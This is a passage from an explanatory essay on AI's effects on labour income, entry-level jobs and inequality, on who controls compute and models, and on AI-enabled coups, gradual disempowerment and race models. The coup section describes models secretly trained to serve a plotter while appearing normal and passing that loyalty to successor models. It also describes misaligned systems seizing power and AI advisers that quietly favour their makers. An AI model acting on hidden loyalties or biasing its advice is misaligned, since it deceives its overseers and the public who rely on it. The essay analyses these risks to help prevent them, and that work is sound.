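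*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, uses a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. This measure is also at its lowest since the series began in 1947. The two percentages count different things, so the difference between 52.8% and 49.6% is not a fall over three months.

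Much of the decline in the labour share came before today's AI. The share fell from 62.8% in late 2000 to 56.0% in late 2011, eleven years before the release of ChatGPT, according to figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2017. Part of the decline is an accounting effect, because changes in tax law encouraged American doctors, lawyers and other business owners to take their earnings as profit instead of salary. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to this shift, according to the economist Jared Bernstein in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (2026).

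Bernstein also gives a simple rule for what remains. The percentage change in the labour share roughly equals growth in hourly pay, minus inflation, minus growth in productivity (output per hour). If hourly pay rises by 3% while inflation is 2% and productivity grows by 2%, the labour share falls by about 1%, say from 50% to 49.5%. Inflation can therefore lower the labour share without any automation. In 2026, a jump in oil costs made American prices rise faster than wages.

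*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by New York Federal Reserve economists on Liberty Street Economics, reports that the labour share had fallen 1.6 percentage points below its level before COVID. The share rose at the start of the recession and declined in the recovery, as it had in earlier cycles. Almost all, if not all, of the fall in the payroll share (which leaves out benefits) between 2019 and 2024 happened within industries, rather than because the economy shifted towards industries that employ fewer people for each dollar of output. This does not rule out AI as a cause, since an industry that automates would show the same pattern. But the declines after the previous two recessions also happened within industries, and generative AI did not exist then.

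Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the falling labour share largely predate AI. He attributes them to about a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring and capital spending, according to *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). In this account, AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains among large firms. Daco does not think the labour share will stop falling at 50%.

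None of these analyses estimates how much of the decline is due to AI. The construction boom can lower the labour share even if AI replaces no workers, because profits from selling chips and renting out computing power count as capital income. AI chips also go out of date quickly, and replacing them raises the allowance for worn-out equipment, which lowers the labour share without giving owners more to spend. Rising share prices, by contrast, make shareholders wealthier without lowering the labour share, because gross domestic income excludes those gains.

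### Entry-level jobs

If AI is replacing workers, the effect should show up in employment records before it shows up in national income. The strongest evidence of replacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. From late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% in the occupations where AI could do the largest share of the work, relative to those where it could do the least. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than as an aid, and pay hardly changed.

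A rival explanation is that technology companies overhired during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly accounted for this by comparing jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hit the whole firm equally. But higher interest rates might have hit a firm's junior programmers harder than its junior salespeople, and the comparison would not remove that difference.

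Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger followed 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and identified the firms that had advertised for staff to bring generative AI into their operations. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms declined relative to junior employment at other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The decline came mostly from hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing them. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that is already reorganising may adopt it just as it cuts entry-level hiring for other reasons.

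Other studies found much less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reports no significant effect on either and rules out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but little of that gain led to higher pay. In the United States, Yale's Budget Lab looked at how quickly people moved between occupations and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

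These results conflict less than they seem to. Young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce, so their losses can have little effect on a national average. Danish employers may also behave differently from American ones. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found a similar mix in March 2026. Unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in exposed jobs, but people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and Anthropic sells the kind of technology they studied.

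In July, Barr drew on the Anthropic study when he said that AI might have made it harder for young people to enter some kinds of work. He also said that there was little evidence of displacement across the economy, citing a survey of corporate executives and a study of job advertisements. In November, he said at an event at Yale that there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI", according to IANS's *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026). He added that AI was starting to replace people in parts of the economy, mostly the young and those new to their work, and that society should prepare for serious short-term disruption.

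This is a central banker's interpretation of other people's research, and those studies mostly cover models much weaker than those of late 2026. It is still evidence against the claim that AI has already put large numbers of people out of work. There is reasonable but disputed support for the narrower claim that AI has made some entry-level jobs harder to get.

### Trials in which weaker workers gained most

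AI could also narrow gaps in pay by giving less skilled people abilities that used to take years to acquire. In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks like those they did at work, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT for the second. People with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better. Those who had done worst on the first task improved most, which narrowed the gap between the best and the worst.

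Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found the same pattern in a real workplace. They studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies. In the 2023 version of the study, agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. The researchers think the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their methods.

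Neither study shows that weaker workers will earn more. An employer whose novices become a third faster can raise their pay or hire fewer of them, and research on entry-level jobs suggests that some employers may be hiring fewer. The best agents also have grounds for complaint, because their conversations helped train a system that made their skill less scarce, while the benefits went to the company and their colleagues. These trials tested AI as an assistant. A system that handled the whole conversation would replace novices instead of making them more productive.

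Competition also favours equality. If many firms sell similar AI, prices fall towards the cost of running it, and much of the benefit goes to customers, including small businesses that could not afford a team of programmers. Barr said in November that competition had kept access fairly broad, and that smaller models might meet most of the needs of some businesses. He also warned that AI has features that have concentrated markets before, such as economies of scale in data and computing. If a few firms dominated, they could charge more and keep more of the gains for their owners.

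Cheap AI does not determine what happens to wages, however. A translator whose clients switch to a free model loses that income whether or not the company that made it profits. Competition among AI companies determines how owners and customers split the gains, but people who sell the same service as the AI may lose either way.

### Between countries and between users

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' plentiful labour. A country with many underemployed workers can quickly raise output per worker by importing existing machines and methods. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that this kind of growth could end if capital could replace labour, because a large workforce would no longer attract investment. Countries' relative incomes would then depend mainly on how much capital they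 already had. A few, such as the Gulf states, might still catch up through their natural resources.

Rich countries face more disruption from AI in the short run. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but 26% in low-income countries, where more people work in farming and other manual jobs. Low-income countries also stand to gain less from AI, particularly where electricity and internet access are poor.

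A tutoring trial in Sierra Leone shows how AI might reduce one kind of inequality while increasing another. Google DeepMind, which was testing its own product, reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. If the gains lasted and spread, they could help pupils there catch up with those elsewhere. But the stronger pupils gained most, so the gap within the classroom grew.

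Nicholas Otis and colleagues found a similar result when they gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser over WhatsApp. Businesses that had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the adviser than without it, while those that had been struggling did about 8% worse. The weaker group tended to ask about harder problems, for which the advice was less useful. Someone running a business also has to judge alone which suggestions are best and which to discard. The support agents in the American study had narrower problems, and their AI system could draw on good answers to the same questions.

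AI use also varies with education. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of American workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school education or less. This gap will widen the existing pay gap if AI mostly makes its users more productive, but less educated workers may be safer for a while if AI mostly replaces its users.

### What is measured and what is projected

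In the United States, it is reasonably well established that employees receive a record or near-record low share of income, that a small minority owns most of the wealth, and that AI has not yet displaced workers across the whole economy. It is also well established that AI can help weaker workers most in some settings and stronger workers most in others. An effect of AI on entry-level hiring is plausible but unsettled. How much AI has contributed to the fall in employees' share of income is unknown.

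Extreme inequality from AI remains a projection, though many people in the field take it seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, about 71% said that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. This result measures concern rather than likelihood, and AI researchers are not experts on wages. Barr presented his two scenarios without predicting either. Carvalho considers it unlikely that the worst case will happen, in which most people become destitute and also lose the political leverage that came from being needed.

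Economists could tell fairly early whether Trammell and Patel's projection was coming true. In the past, when capital became more plentiful relative to labour, each additional unit of capital earned less. If machines were becoming true substitutes for people, owners could keep adding data centres and robots without their returns falling, and growth would speed up because machines could build more machines without more workers. A fall in labour's share of income would not be enough evidence, since tax rules, inflation and a profitable year for chipmakers can all cause one.

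## How could control of AI become political power that nobody can check?

Some researchers fear that control of advanced AI could let its owners overrule voters or courts, because they might no longer need other people's help to run an economy, an army or a government. Owning a large share of a country's capital makes people rich, but it does not by itself give them this power. How likely AI is to do so depends partly on how concentrated it already is.

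### Who owns the chips and who makes the models

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips in large data centres. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Google owned the most, largely in chips of its own design. The chip supplier Nvidia got about half of its data-centre revenue from its four or five biggest customers. These are estimates based on company disclosures, analysts' figures and capital spending, and they miss some owners. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

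The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that make the leading models. OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for their capacity. One of those companies, Google, sells a competing model. This dependence divides control, since neither the developer nor the cloud company can do much without the other. The division may not last, because the top developers could take a much larger share of the world's capacity within a few years.

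Few companies can afford to compete at this level. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost an estimated $480 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Carvalho puts the chips in xAI's Colossus supercomputer at $3 billion to $4 billion, and Stargate, a joint venture that includes OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, announced plans in January 2025 to spend $500 billion on data centres. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that if AI investment crashes, dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals, as happened with American railways, unless regulators act first.

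Even so, no developer has kept a long lead. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and Google was closer to the top than it had been since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By November 11, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, eight points above Google's best score in October.

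Open-weight models match closed models within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

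These figures describe models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Running a downloaded model also requires hardware. A university with a few servers can run some copies of Kimi, but a cloud company can run far more, and for many purposes the number of copies matters as much as their quality.

### From dominant supplier to partner of the state

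Today, a customer who dislikes one AI supplier can switch to another. In January 2025, Carvalho described how that choice could disappear with the US government's help. Carvalho assumes that the best AI will remain expensive to build and depend on trade secrets, that the government fears falling behind China, and that it badly needs economic growth because it has promised pensions and health care it cannot fund.

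Under those pressures, the government exempts AI companies from rules on land use, energy, copyright and data protection. It pays for some of their research, favours a few of them, and guards their models against theft much as it guards nuclear secrets. The companies gradually merge with the intelligence agencies, the military and defence contractors into a partnership that Carvalho calls the AI complex.

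Cheap finance and light regulation then allow these companies to buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and firms that use AI. The AI companies can also take profits from businesses they do not own, through what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose an accounting firm dismisses most of its staff and rebuilds its work around one AI supplier. The supplier can then raise its price until it captures nearly all the savings, because the firm cannot quickly rehire its staff.

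Governments could become dependent in a similar way. If many people lost their jobs, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support. The government would have to negotiate new taxes with the AI companies, which would gain influence over how it spent the money. A company could also punish a critic by supplying a slightly worse model, which would be hard to prove. If it cut off a whole country, the effect would be like a national strike.

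The weakest assumption is that leading AI stays expensive and exclusive. Carvalho acknowledged that DeepSeek-R1, a cheap open-weight model released nine days before the essay, made the opposite much more likely. The short lags of late 2026 also weaken this assumption, because the accounting firm has a decent alternative if a rival is only three months behind. But a government could restrict the strongest models for security reasons, which would give the leading companies legal protection. Profits might instead go to the firms that build services on AI models. In the internet boom, investors expected makers of network equipment such as Cisco to profit most, but Google, Facebook and Amazon did better.

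Carvalho also describes a danger that could arise in a competitive market. If people expect AI to outperform them, they may put less effort into learning difficult skills, and the next generation will have fewer skilled people to learn from. AI would then overtake humans sooner, partly because humans had become less skilled, and people would be easier to do without. This is a conjecture about how people would behave once AI is very capable.

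### Coups that need fewer people

Someone who controls advanced AI could take political power directly instead of gaining it slowly through markets and regulation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

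Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and any of these people may refuse, delay or tell someone. In Gultasli's interview with Davidson, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson gives the example of a president who orders legally doubtful mass surveillance. Officials would probably stall and question whether it was lawful, whereas AI systems could be built to obey completely.

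The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5% chance of warning the authorities, and each decides independently. A plot of 10 people then has about a 60% chance of staying secret, and a plot of 60 has less than 5%. Copies of a single AI system would not decide independently. If one copy is willing to help, the others probably are too, so adding copies hardly increases the plotter's risk. This could also protect the public, because if a developer successfully trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse them.

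Davidson and colleagues describe three ways for a plotter to gain control of such a workforce:

- *A flawed command structure.* An army buys AI systems that obey a particular official rather than the law. That official can order them to take over.
- *Secret loyalties.* Someone at a developer trains a model to serve them while it appears to behave normally. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on, and eventually governments and armies use those successors.
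- *Exclusive access.* A few people have much stronger AI than everyone else and use it to plan, to develop weapons or to hack military systems.

The command-structure route depends on armies letting machines use lethal force without adequate safeguards. Armies have good reasons not to do this, although a war or an arms race could make them rush. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. But a country that fields one such weapon could still be far from having an automated army large enough to defeat everyone else.

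Secret loyalties would have to survive testing. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but so far these have been basic and easy to detect. Testers can put a model in many different situations, inspect its internal workings and search its training data. But they can do this only if the developer lets them, and METR's experience at Anthropic shows that outside evaluators do not control their access or what they may publish.

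Exclusive access would require a much larger lead than any developer seems to have now. Davidson thinks a developer could gain one through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then improve AI even faster. Davidson told Gultasli that there was perhaps a 50% chance of this within five years, and that it could compress ten years of progress into one. At that speed, a rival three months behind would lack the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Outsiders might not notice the lead, because better software doesn't require new data centres and the developer might keep its best systems for its own research. But nobody knows whether the loop would continue for long or soon hit a bottleneck.

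All three routes also require the plotter to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, argued that someone who used AI to overthrow a government would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, since few people would be left to keep the AI in check. This risk might deter sensible plotters, but not reckless ones or those about to lose power anyway.

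### Governments that no longer depend on taxpayers

Citizens could also lose their influence without anyone plotting against them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a state that lives off AI with one that lives off oil, which political scientists call a rentier state. According to Ross's *Politics of the resource curse*, Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in 1970, defining it as a state that receives substantial rents, such as oil revenue, from foreign people, companies or governments.

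Today, a government that pays for schools and hospitals gets some of the money back, because educated and healthy people earn more and pay more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, most tax revenue would come from the companies that owned the AI, and teaching a child mathematics would bring the treasury almost nothing. Officials might still pay for schooling out of kindness or principle, but they would have lost a selfish reason to do so. People who could no longer earn a living would also have less to bargain with if the government stopped paying.

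One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that its scenario assumes AI progress stops after machines can do every job but before they become dangerous. Systems that can run every company can also run companies capable of making chemical or biological weapons. The commenter expected many competing groups to keep building smarter AI that they barely understood, rather than a stable world with a handful of owners. If so, something worse might happen before the curse had time to develop.

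*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument about economies, cultures and states. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot function without human work and cooperation. If AI takes over that work, the unintended influence disappears and the deliberate kind weakens too, because a strike, for example, achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

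Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which states depend on people. Governments need tax revenue from productive citizens, police and soldiers who are willing to obey, and human officials and judges who apply the law with some judgement. AI could replace people in all three roles, even if no official wants that outcome. A ministry that insists on human staff may be slower than a rival country's, and a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies that profit from automation can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

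The result might be comfortable at first. Crime could fall and services could improve while elections continued, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them what the law was and what to change. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems used these resources more profitably.

Unlike in a coup, the winners here might not be human. A company's owners could hold all the shares and still have no real say if AI systems made every decision too quickly for them to follow. Kulveit and colleagues write that making each system do what its designers intended would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

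The most doubtful step is from losing economic importance to losing political power. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and governments court them. A majority without jobs could likewise vote for candidates who promised to tax data centres and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that retired people live in societies that still need most adults to work, pay taxes and keep order. Nobody has seen elections in a society without that need, so the example of retired people cannot settle whether a majority without jobs would keep its political power.

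### Evidence from oil states and coups

All these accounts assume that rulers have needed the work, taxes and obedience of many people, and that this need has limited what rulers could do to them. Applying this to the history of democracy, Carvalho argues that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some wealth and power partly to avoid riots, strikes and revolution. They also supported public education and health care because their factories needed capable workers. AI could remove both the fear of unrest and the need for capable workers.

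Rulers have clearly needed people, but it is harder to show that this need, rather than constitutions, beliefs or habit, restrained them. Oil states offer a partial test because their governments can raise money without much help from their citizens.

Most published studies find that oil and mineral wealth harms democracy, but some careful ones find no effect, or an effect only under certain conditions, and a minority find that it helps. The harm may also be limited to certain periods, such as the years since oil prices soared in the 1970s. The quality of a country's institutions seems to matter a great deal. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it has remained one. This suggests that a government can receive a lot of money from something other than its people's work and still answer to voters, at least if strong institutions came first.

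Oil states also vary in how they treat their people. *From Rents to Welfare* contrasts two predictions. Formal models of politics predict that oil-rich rulers will spend little on welfare, because they gain less from a productive population and fear that public services will help people organise. Rentier state theory predicts generous spending, because rulers can use oil money to buy support. The paper itself argues that rulers become generous when they face a serious threat of being overthrown, as in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s.

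That finding counts against the idea that governments always neglect people whose work they don't need, but it is not reassuring about AI. If rulers share oil money because they fear a revolt, an automated army would remove their reason for sharing. Oil states have never had such an army and still need soldiers, officials and often many foreign workers, so full automation could have much stronger effects than oil.

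The comparison with oil may exaggerate the danger in another respect. An oil state sells mostly to foreigners, who will keep buying even if its citizens are poor. AI companies in a large economy sell much of what they produce at home, directly or through other businesses, so they have some interest in people there having enough income to buy it. That interest would weaken if the companies could sell mainly to governments, rich owners and one another.

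Very small groups have taken power without AI, but their success seems to have depended on how other soldiers responded. According to figures cited by 80,000 Hours, about 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Naunihal Singh explains such cases as coordination games in which most soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so they do what they expect other soldiers to do. If plotters can make success look certain, perhaps by seizing the radio station, the rest of the army may stay in its barracks.

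A small group can therefore start a coup, but it needs many others not to resist and many more to cooperate afterwards. In Gabon, the coup failed when French troops restored M'Ba to office within days. AI could help the group at both stages, by spreading confusion during the coup and doing officials' work afterwards.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever collapsed, although Turkey is now a possible exception. Such countries have widely accepted elections, independent courts and professional armies. They also have complex economies that cannot run without millions of willing workers. Because these things have always occurred together, we cannot tell from the record how much protection each provides. Advanced AI might remove the need for workers while leaving the elections,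 courts and professional norms in place. The evidence makes it reasonable to think that democracy would then be weaker, but not to conclude that it would fail.

### Why power might stay distributed

The simplest reply is that AI may never become capable enough for any of this. People may already resist persuasion fairly well, so a far cleverer system might be only slightly more persuasive. AI research may also get harder as fast as AI gets better at it, in which case no developer would pull far ahead. 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, accepts that either could be true. It cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put full automation of all occupations at 2116. The gap between those answers shows how uncertain the forecasts are.

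Competition could also keep power dispersed. If several companies sell similar models, ordinary people and small organisations can use AI to check what governments and large companies tell them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, but argues that closed developers may gain an advantage by training directly on their users' feedback. It also argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on technical ability, since somebody has to keep paying to train them.

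Powerful people also have reasons to resist. A president, a general and the head of a bank would all lose if one AI company came to control everything. They are rivals of one another, and at present they can defend themselves with armies, laws and money.

Voters may be the most important check on this power. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that a permanent underclass cannot last while a country remains democratic. Few people in either main American party believe strictly in free markets, and voters in both share a dislike of AI. If AI caused most voters serious economic pain, the government would have to respond, for example by taxing AI profits and redistributing them.

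The same essay gives reasons to doubt that democracy is safe. Laws that restrain governments were not written with automated surveillance in mind, and the US executive has adopted AI faster than Congress or the courts have. In one hypothetical example, a government uses a data centre full of AI tax inspectors to pursue its opponents. Human inspectors might resign or talk to a journalist, but the AI inspectors would not. The argument that voters will protect everyone from concentrated power therefore holds only if nobody uses that power to weaken elections first.

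Citizens in late 2026 still have both their votes and their economic importance. If they secure taxes on AI profits and legal limits on automated force while they have both, they may not need their economic importance later. If they wait until most of them have no work to withhold, they will have to rely on rules designed when they still had that leverage.

The two sides expect different things to happen over the next few years, and many would be visible early enough to respond.

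| What to watch | If power is staying distributed | If power is concentrating |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between developers | Rivals and open-weight models remain months behind, even as AI does more of the research | One developer's private models move years ahead |
| Access to the best models | Legislatures, courts and journalists get them about as soon as ministers do | One government and one or two companies keep them |
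| Public money | Governments tax AI profits and keep funding schools as wages fall | Spending on citizens drops as revenue from AI companies rises |
| Armed forces | Several people must approve any use of force, and AI systems refuse unlawful orders | AI systems obey one official, and outsiders cannot inspect them |

In December 2026, the gaps between publicly available models favour the first view, while restricted access to some models gives some support to the second. Anthropic held back a model with strong hacking skills from wide release, and Davidson told Gultasli that the US government was considering restrictions on such systems. This lets a small number of people use tools that everyone else cannot, though there may be good safety reasons for it. The other two rows are mostly untested, because AI companies do not yet provide most of any large country's tax revenue and no army can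 fight a major war without people.

### What separates a monopoly from unchecked rule

A company that dominates its market can overcharge customers, underpay suppliers and lobby for favourable laws. These harms are serious, but regulators can fine the company or break it up, and voters can replace a government that refuses to act. In the extreme case of concentrated power, a few people make all the important decisions about the future and nobody has a practical way to remove them.

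No company today comes close to producing as much as the rest of the world combined. Walmart has the highest revenue of any company, at $680 billion, which equals about 0.6% of world output. Even this overstates Walmart's size, because revenue includes the cost of goods that other firms made. If a company did produce 0.6% of world output and grew by 20% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would take about 33 years to match the rest of the world's combined output. If it doubled every year, it would take less than eight.

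80,000 Hours explains that such growth might come from replacing human labour, on which the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year, about half of its total output. A company with a monopoly on AI that could do most of this work might collect a large part of that sum. To outgrow everyone else permanently, it would have to reach more than half of world output, give up some of the benefits of trade, and stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to keep factions inside the company from outgrowing one another in the same way. Rivals with armies would have strong reasons to interfere. A lead in space technology might let the company claim resources beyond Earth, but it is unclear whether anyone could defend such claims.

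Market dominance would turn into unchecked rule only if several things happened. One developer, or a few acting together, would need a lead that competitors could not close. Their AI would have to replace most people in administration and the armed forces as well as in business. Governments would have to install versions that obeyed the developer or a small group of officials. Finally, everyone else would have to fail to stop this while they still could.

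That last failure is easier to imagine if AI also affects what people know. 80,000 Hours calls this epistemic interference, and it can happen without lies. Companies may keep their progress secret for commercial reasons, events may move too fast for the public to follow, and people may depend on AI advisers that slightly favour their makers. In one invented scenario, the US government creates a council of officials and executives to run AI development, and a company called Apex AI supplies its computer systems. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States. Citizens ask their AI assistants, which run on models from Apex and the competitor, and get persuasive arguments for the merger. The president drops the proposal without the executives needing to break any law.

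A head of state could gain unchecked power even if no company dominated the AI market. The AI could come from five competing suppliers, as long as the systems inside the army and police obeyed that one person. Strict competition policy would keep prices low in such a country but do little to prevent a dictatorship. Conversely, a single company could dominate AI sales for decades without gaining such power if the government inspected its models, taxed its profits and kept people in command of the army.

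Even a successful coup would give its leaders control of only one country, and foreign governments could still oppose them. But if the coup happened in the United States or China while that country was far ahead in AI, its leaders might be able to dominate other countries too. The size of one country's lead over others is therefore as important as the size of one company's lead over its competitors.

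## How does rivalry between states change what is built and deployed?

Governments that want their country to lead in AI can influence how fast companies release new models and how armies use them. A government afraid of losing may accept risks it would otherwise refuse, and its rival may then do the same.

### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

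A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is roughly the payoff it would then expect. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

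With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. It would prefer that to losing, which has a payoff of 0. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 while enmity stays at 1 has the same effect.

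More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams that know each other's capabilities, and 83% with five. Knowing these capabilities can also increase the danger. With two teams, the chance falls to 50% if neither knows its own capability or its rival's, because neither can then react to a close rival.

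These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or safety on such scales. The model assumes that there is one winner, that teams choose their level of safety only once, and that precautions always slow development. In practice, some precautions may help a developer win, because customers and armies want software that works. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every competitor equally.

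### What later models changed

Some later models change who suffers from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many steps. Careful teams spend more and move more slowly, while careless teams bear the risk they create. This fits a company ruined by its own faulty product better than it fits a loss of control that harms everyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the catastrophe hits everyone, yet its size doesn't affect how hard the players race. Each side compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first. If it expects the same catastrophe either way, only the prize affects its choice. Holding back doesn't make anyone safer in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' second team had a reason to hold back because the leader would be safer.

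*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result by separating the harm of losing to a rival from the harm of an AI that nobody controls. Governments can either pause or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. As an illustration, suppose a country values a safe victory at 100, a defeat at 0, a pause by both sides at 50 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and that the risk is the same whether one side races or both do. If its rival pauses, the country gets 50 by pausing too and expects −65 from racing alone. If its rival races, it expects −150 from pausing and −107.5 from racing with an even chance of winning. Each government therefore does best by copying the other, and both would pause if each trusted the other to. If a catastrophe were valued at only −100, the pause would collapse, because a country could expect 70 from racing alone and only 50 from pausing.

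The racers may also be companies rather than countries. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies during the period in which AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. The model assumes that racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that scenario is right, the model predicts that a common rule on how much computing power each company may use for research would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

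Gan also tests weaker remedies. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could otherwise race, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

If all the companies published their findings immediately, however, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result about information, because knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners, whereas having the rival's results removes the lead that the team was racing for. But Gan notes that real releases come late and leave things out, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. A government that fears those rivals may therefore prefer secrecy, even if openness would slow the race at home.

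### "Speed wins"

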